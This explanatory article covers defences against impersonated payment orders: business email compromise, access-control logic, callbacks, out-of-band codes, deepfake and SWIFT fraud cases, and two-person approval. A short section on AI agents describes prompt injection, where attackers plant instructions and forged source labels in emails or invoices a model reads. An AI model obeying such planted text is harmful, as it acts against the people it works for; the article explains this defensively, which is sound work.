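# Verifying commands against impersonation: callbacks, two-person approval, zero trust and their counterparts for AI systems

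## Impersonated commands and what it takes to verify one

An impersonated command is an order from someone who falsely claims the identity or authority of a person entitled to give it. Most organisations encounter these orders as requests for money. Organisations that have lost enough money this way no longer rely on staff to spot false orders. They confirm an order through a separate channel, require a second person to approve it, and give nobody access merely for being senior or inside the building. AI systems that read email, open files and make payments for someone now receive false orders too, and their developers have begun to build counterparts to these procedures.

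An accounts clerk at a mid-sized company receives an email in the finance director's name. The sender writes that a regular supplier has changed banks, and asks the clerk to enter the new account details and pay the outstanding $48,000 invoice today. The sender also mentions being about to board a flight. The supplier and invoice are real and the amount is ordinary, but the new account belongs to a thief. Later, the company gives the clerk's job to an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as email and a payment system, and the agent receives the same email.

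### How the fraud works

The FBI calls this fraud business email compromise, or BEC. *Business E-mail Compromise*, a public notice from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) with figures up to May 2016, describes the pattern. The thieves first learn who makes the company's wire transfers and what steps a transfer needs, sometimes by sending phishing emails to collect names and travel dates. They then either spoof an email address, for example by replacing an underscore with a hyphen, or break into the real account. They send the request to the employee who normally handles payments. In one version, a long-standing supplier appears to ask for payment into a different account. In another, an executive appears to order a transfer. In a third, a supposed lawyer presses for speed and secrecy, often near the end of the working day. The clerk's email combines the supplier and executive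 versions.

A thief who has broken into a real mailbox can wait before acting. IC3's later notice, *Business Email Compromise*, describes intruders who follow a property sale through one participant's email and then ask for a change of bank account. Thieves also take their time with city halls. Everett (2026) reported in October, in *Mobile's finance chief says scammers worked City Hall for months*, that the thieves who took $14.7 million from Mobile, Alabama, had started their con in May, according to the city's finance director.

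Sums close to the clerk's $48,000 are fairly common. An Ontario electrical firm lost $36,000 to criminals posing as a business contact, Foran (2026) reported in November in *This Ontario small business lost $36,000 in an email scam*. *AI-Assisted Executive Impersonation Fuels Invoice Fraud at Organizations*, a summary from the IT services firm Capstone Technologies Group, says Microsoft tracked more than a million emails that impersonated executives and carried fake invoices for nearly $50,000.

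### What it costs

Victims reported $3.05 billion in losses from business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, across 24,768 complaints, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). That is about $123,000 per complaint, and only investment fraud caused larger losses. Reported BEC losses were similar in the two previous years, at $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. These totals leave out victims who never filed a complaint.

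Getting the money back depends on speed and sometimes on luck. The FBI's recovery team asks banks to freeze stolen funds before the thieves can move them. In 2025 it froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it took up, which included BEC and other frauds. One of those cases began in March 2025, when a Missouri home buyer wired more than $1.3 million on the instructions of a fake title company. The team had the receiving account frozen. A month later, a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same account. Because the thieves had reused the account, the earlier freeze led the receiving bank to ask the city's bank whether the wire instructions were valid, and the city's bank was able to recall the wire.

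It is hard to tell from the same data how much of this fraud is due to AI. The FBI labeled 22,364 complaints "AI Related", with $893 million in losses, but the label means only that the complaint mentions AI. Investment scams account for $632 million of those losses. Only 135 of the complaints were BEC, with about $30 million lost, or 1% of all BEC losses. The true share could well be higher, since a clerk who receives a fluent email cannot tell whether a person or a model wrote it. But the requests were already convincing without language models. A decade ago, IC3 was describing them as well-worded and specific to the victim's business.

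### Who sent it, is it intact, and may they order this?

Before paying, the clerk needs to know who sent the message, whether the text is what the sender wrote, whether the message is current rather than a repeat of an earlier one, and whether the sender is entitled to order this particular action. Establishing the first two is called authentication, and establishing the last is called authorization.

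These are separate questions, but they are easy to confuse because in daily life a familiar voice usually settles all of them at once. The director may have written the email, while someone else changed the account number in the attached invoice. The email may be an exact copy of one the director sent in March, sent again in April by someone hoping for a second payment. Or the director may have written every word this afternoon, but company rules do not let a director change a supplier's bank details.

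Nothing reassuring in the clerk's email answers any of these questions. The title "Finance Director" tells the clerk what the sender may do only once the clerk knows that the sender is the finance director, and anyone can type the words. A familiar tone doesn't help either, because a thief inside the director's mailbox can copy it from years of the director's own emails. Signatures on documents can also be forged. *What a $545,000 email scam in a South Carolina beach town reveals* (Sellers, 2026) describes a scam that involved a forged signature, an altered address and a swapped bank account.

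Urgency carries some information, and IC3 advises suspicion of anyone who presses for secrecy or quick action. But genuine requests can also be urgent, as when an invoice is due that day or a director is about to board a plane, so neither urgency nor its absence proves whether a message is genuine. Inside knowledge shows only that the sender knows details such as the supplier's name, the invoice number and the director's travel plans. Thieves collect these facts before they write, and IC3 found that fraudulent emails had coincided with the travel dates of the executives they imitated. A detail can identify a sender only if an impostor could not have it, which rules out anything in a mailbox the impostor might be able to read.

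### A logic of orders

Computer scientists had to make these distinctions exact because a computer can't fall back on recognizing a familiar voice. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) uses a standard model of access control, in which a principal (a person, machine or program that makes requests) asks to do something to an object, such as a file. A guard called the reference monitor grants or refuses the request. Its decision requires answers to "Who said this?" (authentication) and "Who is trusted to access this?" (authorization).

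Their notation has two basic forms, and a third comes from a companion paper of 1993, Abadi, Burrows and colleagues, in *A Calculus for Access Control in Distributed Systems*:

- *A says s*: the guard may proceed as though principal A had made the statement s. The statement can be a fact or a command.
- *A speaks for B*: if A says something, the guard may take it that B says it too. A terminal speaks for the user sitting at it, and a cryptographic key speaks for the person who holds it.
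- *A controls s*: shorthand for "if A says s, then s". It records that the guard trusts A on s, and where s is a command, that the guard will obey A when A gives it.

Permission then follows in one step of ordinary logic:

1. A says s.
2. A controls s, which means: if A says s, then s.
3. Therefore s.

For a command, the conclusion, line 3, means that the action may go ahead. Authentication establishes line 1, and authorization establishes line 2. Neither line can be derived from the other, and line 3 requires both.

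Suppose D is the finance director and *pay* is the statement "the $48,000 invoice may be paid". The company's rules supply line 2, D controls *pay*, but the clerk still needs line 1, D says *pay*. Lampson and colleagues point out that people never speak to a computer directly; their words always arrive over some channel, such as a wire, a network address or an encrypted connection. Line 1 therefore has to be derived. If the message comes over channel K, and K speaks for D, then K says *pay* gives D says *pay*, and the payment may go ahead.

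If the thief writes from a look-alike address, F, the clerk has F says *pay*, and nothing connects F to D. The message is closer to F says (D says *pay*), because F is quoting the director. Lampson and colleagues treat quotation as a separate case and warn that the one who quotes "could be mistaken or lying". To conclude D says *pay* from the quotation, the clerk would also need the premise that F controls (D says *pay*), meaning that F is trustworthy about what the director says. A clerk who believes the name on the sender line has added that premise without noticing.

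The thief cannot supply the missing link by announcing it, even repeatedly. In the logic, "This is my private address, please use it from now on" becomes F says (F speaks for D). The logic's rule for appointing a spokesman, the handoff rule, is that if D says that F speaks for D, then F speaks for D. The statement has to come from D or from someone who already speaks for D.

The case is harder when a thief is inside the director's real mailbox. The clerk has K says *pay*, and the company has always assumed that K, the mailbox, speaks for D, the director, so the clerk can still derive that D says *pay*. The assumption has been false since the thief learned the password, but the clerk cannot tell this from the proof. Lampson and colleagues acknowledge that their theory takes facts about channels as assumptions. The logic does make the doubtful premise explicit, namely that this mailbox speaks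 for this person. More evidence from the same mailbox cannot test that premise, which is why companies telephone the director on a number they already have.

The other premise, about what the director controls, can also protect companies more than it usually does. Abadi's lecture slides *Calculi for Access Control* give an example with two files. B controls the deletion of file 1, and A speaks for B. A asks to delete files 1 and 2 together. The rules permit deleting file 1 but not file 2, because nobody has established that B controls the deletion of file 2. The clerk's email also combines two commands: a payment (*pay*) and a change to the supplier's bank details (*change*). If the company's rules state that D controls *pay* but not that D controls *change*, then even a message from the director's own account, whoever typed it, justifies only the payment. The $48,000 then goes to the supplier's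 account already on file.

Someone still has to be able to approve a change of bank details. The logic allows for joint principals, where A and B together say s only if A says s and B says s. A company can therefore require two signatures for *change*. Companies do this in practice and call it dual authorization.

The notation does not cover whether a message is recent or a replay. Abadi and colleagues state that they do not explain how anyone comes to believe that a message is recent, and the 1992 theory also leaves out timeliness. Under the rules alone, the director's genuine order from March authorizes the payment again if someone resends it in April. An organisation has to deal with this separately, for instance by including the invoice number and date in the command, so that a second copy orders only a payment the company has already made. Lampson and colleagues also suggest, informally,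 that a conclusion should last only as long as its shortest-lived premise, so that an order stops being valid when the authority behind it ends.

Perhaps the largest difference between this guard and the clerk is how they handle a missing premise. Lampson and colleagues want their system to be "fail-secure", meaning that a failure in an untrusted part may cause the system to wrongly refuse access, but not to wrongly grant it. A busy clerk, however, tends to pay unless something looks wrong, and BEC thieves work to make their requests look normal.

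### The same email, read by a model

When an AI agent takes over the clerk's job, the rules about who controls what can stay the same, but it becomes harder to establish who "says" what. A language model receives everything as one long text input, including the company's instructions, the director's email, the supplier's invoice and a line in that invoice stating that the director has approved the new account. Each passage may carry a label naming its source, but the labels are text too, and an outsider can write a convincing one. Lampson and colleagues considered single channels that carry several labelled streams and concluded that "the subchannels are no more trustworthy than the main channel". In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this weakness by planting instructions in material that a model reads, so that the model obeys them instead of the people it works for.

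The human clerk could check the email by telephone, but an agent has only the channels that its builders connect to it, and whatever comes back over them arrives as more text. The software around the model often has information that the model lacks, such as which account logged in, which server delivered the email, and which key signed a file. What could show a model that a passage has the finance director's authority, and does the model have to do the checking itself?

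## Confirming a command on a second channel

Out-of-band verification means confirming a command over a channel independent of the one it arrived on. For example, a clerk who doubts an email from the finance director can telephone the director to check. If the clerk calls a number already on file, this is a callback. A thief who controls the director's mailbox would then have to take over the telephone as well.

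### A callback, step by step

Suppose the company requires a callback before anyone pays into a new bank account. The clerk would then do the following:

1. Hold the order. No money moves until the check is complete, so a thief gains nothing by setting a deadline. If nobody answers, the hold stays in place.
2. Take the number from existing records, such as the staff directory or the supplier's original contract. The number in the email or on the attached invoice may ring on the thief's desk.
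3. Reach the named person. An assistant or colleague may sincerely repeat what a forged email said.
4. Ask that person to state the amount and the account. If the clerk reads them out instead, a distracted director can say yes without noticing that the account is wrong.
5. Log who called, when, on which number, and what the answer was. This makes it harder for staff to claim calls they never made, and managers can see how often people skip the check.
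6. Release exactly the payment that the person confirmed. Otherwise a thief could let a harmless order pass the check and alter it afterwards.

Calling the wrong person to confirm a command can do more harm than not calling, because it makes everyone feel safer. U.S. Bank's *BEC*, a guide for business customers, gives a fictional example. A company's controller receives an email from an address that resembles the chief executive's and prepares a wire transfer. The company requires a second approver, who calls the controller to check. Nobody calls the chief executive, who is on vacation. The controller believes the email is real and confirms that the chief executive sent the order. The approver has only the controller's word for this but approves the transfer, and the money goes to the thieves.

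The right person to call depends on what needs confirming. The finance director can confirm an order to pay the supplier, but probably doesn't know the supplier's account number. The clerk has to confirm that with the supplier, by calling a number the company had before the email came. In U.S. Bank's other example, thieves break into a supplier's real email accounts and request a change of bank details in an existing exchange. The customer's manager enters the new account. The day after payment, the manager emails the supplier to say that the money is on its way, and only then learns of the fraud. So the clerk may need to make two calls about a single email, one to the supplier about the account and one to the director about the payment.

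### How many forged orders get through

A callback fails if nobody makes the call, or if the thief controls the second channel as well. Let *s* be the chance that staff skip the check on a forged order, and *c* the chance that the thief also controls the second channel. The chance that the order passes is then

s + (1 − s)c

Suppose *s* is 5% and *c* is 2%. Of 1,000 forged orders, 50 pass because nobody calls. Staff check the other 950, and 19 of those pass because the thief answers. That makes 69. These percentages are invented, but they help in comparing mistakes:

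| Chance of a skipped check (s) | Chance the thief controls the second channel (c) | Forged orders paid, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 69 |
| 1% | 2% | 30 |
| 25% | 2% | 265 |
| 5% | 98%, because the clerk calls the number in the email | 981 |

A diligent clerk who calls the number in the message does almost no better than one who makes no call at all.

Both inputs are easy to underestimate. The relevant *s* is the rate for forged orders, and thieves choose moments when a check is inconvenient. The relevant *c* is the chance that a thief who already holds the first channel also holds the second. Someone who has broken into the director's laptop may well be able to read the director's text messages if they appear on that laptop.

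The formula also assumes that the real director always rejects a forged order, but a busy director might approve one by mistake. If *m* is the chance of that, the formula becomes s + (1 − s)(c + (1 − c)m). With *m* at 3%, the count rises from 69 orders to 97. Asking the director to state the amount and account is meant to keep *m* low.

Confirming only the person is weaker than confirming the transaction as well. If a thief has altered the invoice attached to a director's genuine email, the clerk may call and ask, "Did you send me an invoice to pay?" The director truthfully says yes, and the clerk pays the thief.

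### What makes a second channel separate

The same problem arises when people log in to a website, where the rules are more exact. The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) from NIST, the US standards institute, set requirements for "out-of-band authenticators", usually telephones, which people use to prove who they are over a second channel. The website generates a random secret of at least six digits and sends it to the person's phone, and the person types it into the browser. Alternatively, the website shows the secret in the browser and the person enters it on the phone. Transferring the secret from one channel to the other ties the phone to that particular login.

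The code expires after 10 minutes and works only once, so a thief cannot replay it. NIST also requires a limit on failed attempts for codes this short. A thief who gets five guesses at a six-digit code has a 5 in 1,000,000 chance of hitting the right one.

NIST no longer accepts a more convenient method, in which the phone shows a code to compare with the one in the browser and asks for approval. People approved without comparing. Attackers also sent request after request until someone approved one to stop the annoyance, a technique known as an authentication fatigue attack. Choosing the right code from a short list doesn't satisfy NIST either, because people can guess. (Approval prompts for AI agents run into similar trouble.)

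NIST bars email as the second channel because a mailbox may need only a password to open, and attackers can intercept or reroute messages in transit. By this standard, a clerk who writes to the director's private email address for confirmation has not made an out-of-band check. The two channels may end on the same device only if it doesn't leak information between them without the person's participation.

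NIST allows services to send codes by telephone call or text message, but it classes these methods as "restricted" and requires services that use them to offer an alternative. It says services should check for warning signs, such as a recent change of SIM card or a transfer of the number to another carrier, before they send a code by telephone.

NIST does not class even a well-designed out-of-band code as phishing-resistant. A thief can ask the victim for the code on a fake login page and pass it on to the real site within the 10 minutes it is valid. The code shows that the phone's holder took part, but the holder may be mistaken about what they were confirming.

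### Binding the code to one payment

European payment law addresses this by tying the code to the transaction, which it calls dynamic linking. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) requires banks and other payment firms to show the payer the amount and the payee. The code must be specific to both, so changing either makes it invalid. Each code works only once, and the payer is blocked after at most five consecutive failed attempts.

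In one possible design, the clerk's phone holds a secret key and the bank can check codes made with it. The clerk enters a payment of €48,000 to the supplier, the phone displays the amount and the supplier, and software on the phone computes a code from the key, the amount and the supplier's account. If malicious software on the clerk's computer swaps in a different account, the bank's check fails because the code was computed from the original one. The regulation does not require a particular technology. Its recitals mention one-time passwords and digital signatures among the options, and the European Banking Authority, which answers questions about the rules, says the code need not be computed on the payer's own device.

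The display needs protection too. If malicious software showed the supplier's name while the phone computed a code for the thief's account, the clerk would approve the wrong payment with a valid code. The regulation therefore requires firms to protect what the payer sees as well as the code. Firms must also ensure that a breach of one authentication element, such as a password, does not undermine the others, and add safeguards when one phone or computer handles several of them.

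Dynamic linking would not have prevented the fraud in the original example, however. The clerk believes that the thief's account is the supplier's, enters it, sees it on the screen and approves it, so the code is valid for that account. A company therefore needs a callback to the supplier to check whose account it is, as well as dynamic linking to protect the payment from alteration after the clerk approves it.

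The regulation also has gaps where businesses are likely to notice them:

- Companies often pay many suppliers at once. For a batch, the code covers the total amount and the list of payees. A question submitted to the European Banking Authority raises the difficulty of doing this when a file may hold thousands of account numbers. Nobody will read them all on a phone. On the regulation's wording, moving money from one listed payee to another would also leave the total, and so perhaps the code, unchanged.
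- Payers can keep a list of trusted payees. Changing the list requires strong authentication, but later payments to anyone on it may not. If a thief's account gets onto the list under a supplier's name, the most important check has already failed.
- Banks may skip the procedure for dedicated corporate payment systems if regulators are satisfied that those are at least as secure.

### When the thief supplies the second channel

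In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in the UK, about a confidential transaction. The employee was suspicious at first, but less so after a video meeting with what looked and sounded like the financial officer and other colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about $25.6 million, according to *A deepfake ‘CFO’ tricked the British design firm* (Prakash, 2024).

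The thieves had arranged the meeting, so they controlled the second channel too and *c* was 1, although a face and voice confirming a written order can look like a successful out-of-band check. Their control of the invitation mattered more than the quality of the fake. The fraud came to light when the employee checked with the head office in the UK, which is roughly what a callback would have required before the first transfer. Dezeen reports that the transfers went to five bank accounts, so the employee had several natural points at which to stop and call.

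The meeting may have been quite crude. Police believed the thieves had made it in advance from public video and audio, according to *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong security secretary's reply to a legislator, which does not name Arup. The thieves did not really interact with the employee. They gave their instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext and continued by instant message. Asking the people on screen a simple question might have exposed the fraud. In a second case that May, a trading company's employee spent nearly 30 minutes in a video meeting with a fake financial officer and sent almost HK$4 million.

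Hong Kong police advise people to ask a caller to turn their head, to test them through the conversation, and to verify requests for money with a telephone call. The head-turning test relies on flaws in the thieves' software, and those flaws may not last. Arup's chief information officer, Rob Greig, says in the World Economic Forum's *This happens more frequently than people realize* (2025) that he made a live fake of himself in about 45 minutes with open-source software. It wasn't very convincing, but he is not a specialist forger. Relying on staff to notice a fake face is also not much better than relying on them to notice a fake email, because most people are poor at spotting deepfakes. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) puts their accuracy at 55–60%, when guessing would give about 50%.

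Frauds like Arup's were still rare in police records at the time. The Hong Kong Government later reported that police had received three deepfake fraud cases between January and November 2024, and those included romance scams as well as impersonated employees. A company that prepares for faked video meetings should also prepare for ordinary email fraud, and the same callback works against both.

### Hijacked numbers and cloned voices

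A callback to the correct number still fails if the thief has taken over the number. A thief can trick or bribe a mobile carrier into moving the director's number to a new SIM card, or have the number transferred to a different carrier, which is called porting. Calls and texts to the director then go to the thief, even if the clerk follows every step of the callback procedure.

A thief can also corrupt the company's records. Posing as the supplier, the thief emails a new telephone number, then a month later emails a new bank account. When the clerk calls the number on file to confirm the account, the thief answers. NIST's login rules address this risk by treating a change of telephone number as the registration of a new authenticator, with its own checks. A company can likewise confirm any new number through the old one, and call a switchboard or landline to confirm large payments.

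A cloned voice alone does not defeat a callback that the clerk places, because it does not redirect calls from the director's phone. Cloning does help a thief who calls the clerk, because the clerk then has only the voice to judge by. It also helps a thief who has hijacked the director's number, because he is much less likely to sound wrong when he answers the clerk's call.

Agreeing on a secret beforehand could stop a thief who controls someone's phone number and can imitate their voice. In VentureBeat's *$25 million deepfake that human review, MFA and liveness detection all missed*, Alex Philips, chief information officer of NOV, recommends pre-shared secrets or a question that only the two people involved could answer. ThePrint lists "safe words" alongside callbacks to numbers verified in advance.

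But anyone with access to a mailbox can find a safe word that was once emailed, and anyone listening on a compromised line can use one spoken there on the next call. Private questions have a similar weakness, since colleagues discuss holidays and dinners in writing. NIST doesn't let services prompt people for security questions, such as the name of a first pet, when they choose a password. A question about a face-to-face conversation the two people had last week is better, but it is hard to turn into a rule that a clerk can apply to a supplier they have never met.

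### Bangladesh Bank: the queries nobody saw

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which held the bank's dollars. They sent the orders over SWIFT, the messaging network banks use for international transfers. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2016), the New York Fed said the orders were "fully authenticated by the SWIFT messaging system". That was accurate, since the orders came through Bangladesh Bank's own connection under an operator's stolen credentials. Authentication showed which bank's system had sent the orders, but not whether bank employees had sent them.

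According to the Reuters reporters Das and Spicer, 35 orders totaling nearly $1 billion reached the New York Fed within about four hours on Thursday, February 4. It was late evening in Dhaka, and the Bangladeshi weekend was about to start. The Fed rejected all 35 because they lacked the names of intermediary banks. The thieves corrected the format and sent them again, and five orders, totaling $101 million, went through automatically.

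The Fed had several reasons to query the orders. Bangladesh Bank had sent 285 payment orders in the previous eight months, fewer than two per working day, and none to an individual, a source close to the bank told Das and Spicer. Most of the new orders were to individuals. *The New York Fed Came This Close* (Bentley, 2016) reports that some of the orders the Fed blocked carried false names that also appeared on the four payments thieves eventually collected. But the Fed's checks focused on sanctions and money laundering. Its general counsel, Thomas Baxter, told a member of Congress that the Fed relied on SWIFT to verify orders and had no measures "designed to protect our customers from an unauthorized transfer", according to Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Theft*.

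Fed staff questioned the orders, but only over SWIFT. They queried 12 of them at the end of Thursday, and on Friday they sent two more messages, about four of the completed payments and the 30 remaining orders. The thieves had disabled the printer for Bangladesh Bank's SWIFT messages, so nobody in Dhaka saw the questions. An official who found the printer tray empty on Friday morning told the police, "We thought it was a common problem just like any other day" (Insurance Journal, 2016). His colleagues could not print the messages until Saturday.

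Bangladesh Bank then struggled to reach the Fed in New York. Its SWIFT system was not fully working, and staff had no emergency contact there. They found an email address on the Fed's website and sent three messages asking it to stop all payments, then phoned and faxed. The Fed monitored those contacts only on weekdays. On Monday Bangladesh Bank got a SWIFT message through, and that evening, New York time, the Fed said it had alerted the other banks involved. A $20 million transfer to Sri Lanka had already come back because of a spelling mistake. The other $81 million had gone to the Philippines, and only $68,305 was left in the accounts when the bank there froze them.

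The Fed's queries had a similar purpose to a callback, but they broke its most important rules. Staff sent them over the same channel that had carried the forged orders, and sent some after the money had left. No one reached Dhaka about the 30 orders still on hold, but this did little harm because the money, some $850 million, stayed in New York anyway. Luck played a large part in that hold. The Fed looked more closely because some orders included the word "Jupiter", which was part of a Philippine bank's address and also the name of a shipping company under US sanctions.

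### How well callbacks work, and what they cost

U.S. Bank says that callbacks can stop nearly all BEC scams, but offers no data. The claim is plausible for thieves who control only an email account. Neither the claim nor the Arup and Bangladesh cases, which drew attention because the thieves succeeded, are controlled evidence. Loss totals such as IC3's don't measure how often callbacks work, because they are based on complaints, and a clerk who stops a fraudulent order with a phone call may never file one.

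A good test would assign some offices to a strict callback rule and others to their usual practice, send both groups realistic forged orders, and compare how many each would have paid. A single company can at least estimate its own *s* by running realistic tests of whether staff follow controls, as U.S. Bank suggests. It can make a second estimate from its log of callbacks on ordinary payments. *c* is harder to estimate because it depends on how often thieves who target the company can also take over a telephone number.

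The drawbacks of callbacks are easier to see. After the theft, Bangladesh Bank required the New York Fed to call one of two or three officials, whose voice samples the Fed held, before executing its SWIFT orders. By August 2016 the two banks had agreed to withdraw the extra security measures, according to two sources in Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh’s Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016). The New York Fed wanted to drop the calls because they delayed genuine payments, though an official in Dhaka wanted more time to improve the system first. At the earlier rate of fewer than two orders per working day, the Fed would not have had many calls to make, but someone in Dhaka had to be there to answer them in the evening, when it was morning in New York.

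## Separation of duties and two-person approval

A callback protects a company only if the clerk makes it. The company can depend less on any one employee by dividing the work of paying an invoice so that nobody can complete it alone. This is called separation of duties. Banks usually apply it as the maker-checker rule, in which one employee, the maker, enters a payment and another, the checker, confirms it before the money moves. Dual authorization is stricter because both people must have the authority to approve the payment, whereas a maker doesn't need that authority.

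Companies use these rules mainly to stop their own employees from stealing and to catch mistakes, but the rules also make impersonation harder. A thief who has convinced the clerk that the finance director wants $48,000 sent to a new account still needs the checker to approve the payment.

### Who may approve what

The simplest way to separate duties is by job. Clerks may only enter payments, and managers may only approve them. Software can enforce this fixed separation using a list of who holds which job. But if the only manager goes on holiday, either nobody can pay the suppliers, or the manager leaves a password with the clerk, who can then do both jobs while the records show two people entering and approving payments.

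Per-transaction separation is more flexible. Anyone on the accounts team may enter a payment and anyone may approve one, but nobody may approve a payment they entered themselves. A team of three can keep working when one of them is away. But the software has to record who entered each payment, because a person's job no longer determines what they may approve.

The company also has to count changes to bank details as transactions that need a checker. If only payments need one, the clerk can change the supplier's bank details alone on Monday and enter the payment on Tuesday. The checker then sees a familiar supplier, a real invoice and an ordinary amount, and has no reason to refuse.

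### Two keys and four steps

Computer scientists took up the idea in the 1970s. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) lists "separation of privilege" as one of eight principles for designing secure systems. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that a lock that needs two keys is more robust than a lock that needs one. Different people, organisations or programs can hold the keys, and then "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to open the lock. They gave bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons as examples, and credited the observation to R. Needham, who made it in 1973.

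In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson built a model of commercial security around the same idea. They argued that businesses worry less about secrecy than armies do, and more about fraud and error. In their model, people can change important data, such as account balances, only through approved programs, and the system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. Someone must certify that the list separates duties properly, and a person who certifies a program may not run it.

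Clark and Wilson's example was a purchase in four steps: authorizing the order, recording the arrival of the goods, recording the arrival of the invoice, and authorizing payment. An employee who controls all four can pay an imaginary supplier for imaginary goods. If different employees control them, one employee's false records are likely to conflict with another's true ones. Employees can still conspire, so Clark and Wilson suggested choosing the participants at random so that conspirators can't count on working together.

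These four steps would not stop the fraud against the clerk, because the order, the goods and the invoice are all genuine and only the account number is false. Separating duties works best when each person contributes different evidence, and here nobody has evidence about the account.

Real systems soon departed from the early models. Nash and Poland described a per-transaction rule from commercial practice that the mechanisms in the US Defense Department's security criteria could not enforce by themselves. They also examined a widely used product for protecting financial transactions. They concluded that it enforced a sensible form of separation of duties but satisfied neither the Defense Department's criteria nor Clark and Wilson's rules.

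### Any two of three

If a payment needs two particular approvers, one absence delays it. Many organisations therefore accept approval from any *k* of *n* entitled people, such as any two of three. If each approver is independently available 90% of the time, two particular approvers are both available 81% of the time, while at least two of three are available 97.2% of the time.

Letting any two of three approvers release an order also helps the thief, who then has three pairs of people to try. If each approver independently passes 10% of forged orders, a fixed pair passes 1% of them. With three approvers who all see every order, 2.8% get through.

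Software can enforce a *k*-of-*n* rule by counting separate signatures. Threshold signatures achieve the same thing with a single cryptographic key, divided so that any *k* holders can sign together but fewer cannot. They build on a method of sharing secrets that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. To share the key 7 among three people so that any two can use it:

1. Pick a random slope, say 4, and draw the line *y* = 7 + 4*x*.
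2. Give the three holders the heights of the line at *x* = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19.
3. Any two of these points fix the line, and the line meets the vertical axis at 7. A single point fits a line through any key at all, so one holder alone learns nothing.

For larger values of *k*, the line becomes a curve that takes *k* points to determine. Real systems also use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock.

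The holders should not pool their shares to rebuild the key, because whoever assembled it could then sign alone. In some schemes, a signature is the key multiplied by a value *h* computed from the message. The first holder computes 11*h* and the third computes 19*h*. Anyone can then combine the two to get the correct signature without seeing the key, 7: (3 × 11*h* − 19*h*) ÷ 2 = 7*h*. With ordinary numbers, an outsider could divide the signature by *h* to recover the key, so real schemes use mathematical objects for which nobody knows a practical way to do that.

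The finished signature shows that at least two holders' shares took part. Whether the holders understood what they were signing is a separate matter.

### How much a second approver adds

Let *q* be the chance that an approver approves a forged order. If two approvers make mistakes independently, the chance that both approve it is *q*². If *q* is 10%, a single approver approves 100 of every 1,000 forged orders, and a pair approves 10.

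Two approvers in one company are rarely independent, however. They may read the same forged email, look at the same payment screen and share the same reluctance to bother the finance director. Let *b* be the share of each approver's errors that come from a common cause, and so affect both of them at once. The chance that both pass a forged order is then

*bq* + ((1 − *b*)*q*)²

With *q* at 10% and *b* at 20%, the common cause fools both approvers 2% of the time. Each is also fooled separately 8% of the time, and these errors coincide in 0.64% of cases. The total is 2.64%, over two and a half times the 1% for independent approvers. Engineers make similar calculations for backup pumps and generators, which can also fail together.

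| Share of errors with a common cause (*b*) | Forged orders that pass both approvers, with *q* at 10% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00% |
| 5% | 1.40% |
| 20% | 2.64% |
| 50% | 5.25% |
| 100% | 10.00% |

In the bottom row the second approver adds nothing but delay.

If *b* is 20% and any common cause would fool all three approvers, adding the third lowers the figure only from 2.64% to 2.05%, and adding more can't bring it below 2%. Halving *b* with only two approvers lowers it to 1.81%. So a company with two approvers probably gains more by giving the second one separate evidence, such as the result of a callback to the supplier, than by hiring a third.

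These values of *q* and *b* are invented. Good measurements for payment approvers are hard to find, but researchers have observed second checkers in hospitals.

### Nurses who check each other

Many hospitals require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the drug and dose without hearing the first nurse's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse shares information that may influence the second, for instance by announcing the dose and asking for agreement.

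In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), Westbrook and colleagues had observers follow 298 nurses on nine wards of a children's hospital as they gave 5,140 doses. A reviewer who did not know which doses the nurses had double-checked then compared the observers' notes with the medical records to find errors. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. Nurses gave 92.5% of these a primed check, 1.0% (36 doses) an independent check, and 6.5% an incomplete check or none.

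Among doses for which policy required a double-check, the researchers found no significant link between double-checking and errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher. Almost all of the checks were primed, so the result is evidence about primed checks, and the 36 doses checked independently are far too few to show what independent checks can do.

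The results looked better where checking was optional. Nurses chose to double-check 416 of 1,577 such doses, and the odds of an error in those doses were 29% lower. Perhaps people check more carefully when they decide for themselves that a check is worthwhile. But nurses who choose to check may also differ from nurses who don't, or handle different medicines, and an observational study can't fully separate these explanations.

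Other studies do little to settle the question. In *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), Koyama, Maddox and colleagues reviewed 13 studies, including two randomised trials in hospitals and one in a simulated setting, and rated three of the 13 as good quality. One of those three found fewer errors with double-checking, one found no association, and one reported only how often staff complied. Compliance ranged from 52% to 97% across the studies that measured it. Only three of the 13 reported whether and how they distinguished independent checks from primed ones. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a patient-safety organisation, agreed that good studies were scarce but titled its reply *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*.

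Staff who carry out a check may still skip most of it. In *Opioid Room of Horrors* (2025), a simulation exercise for hospital staff, participants performed a median of one of the seven items in a double-check. Just under half checked the dose, and fewer than 30% performed any other item.

A payment approver who asks the clerk, "This is the new account the director wanted, isn't it?" is making a primed check. The approver's call to the deceived controller in U.S. Bank's example was also a primed check. To check independently, the approver would have to start from the supplier's contract and the director's own confirmation, without first hearing the clerk's view.

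*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that nurses skipped checks because of interruptions, heavy workloads, the lack of a second nurse and a belief that the risk was low. Some of these reasons would be familiar in an accounts office. The review also cites evidence that each checker may rely on the other, and that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior's work. A thief impersonating a finance director could exploit the same hesitation in junior accounts staff.

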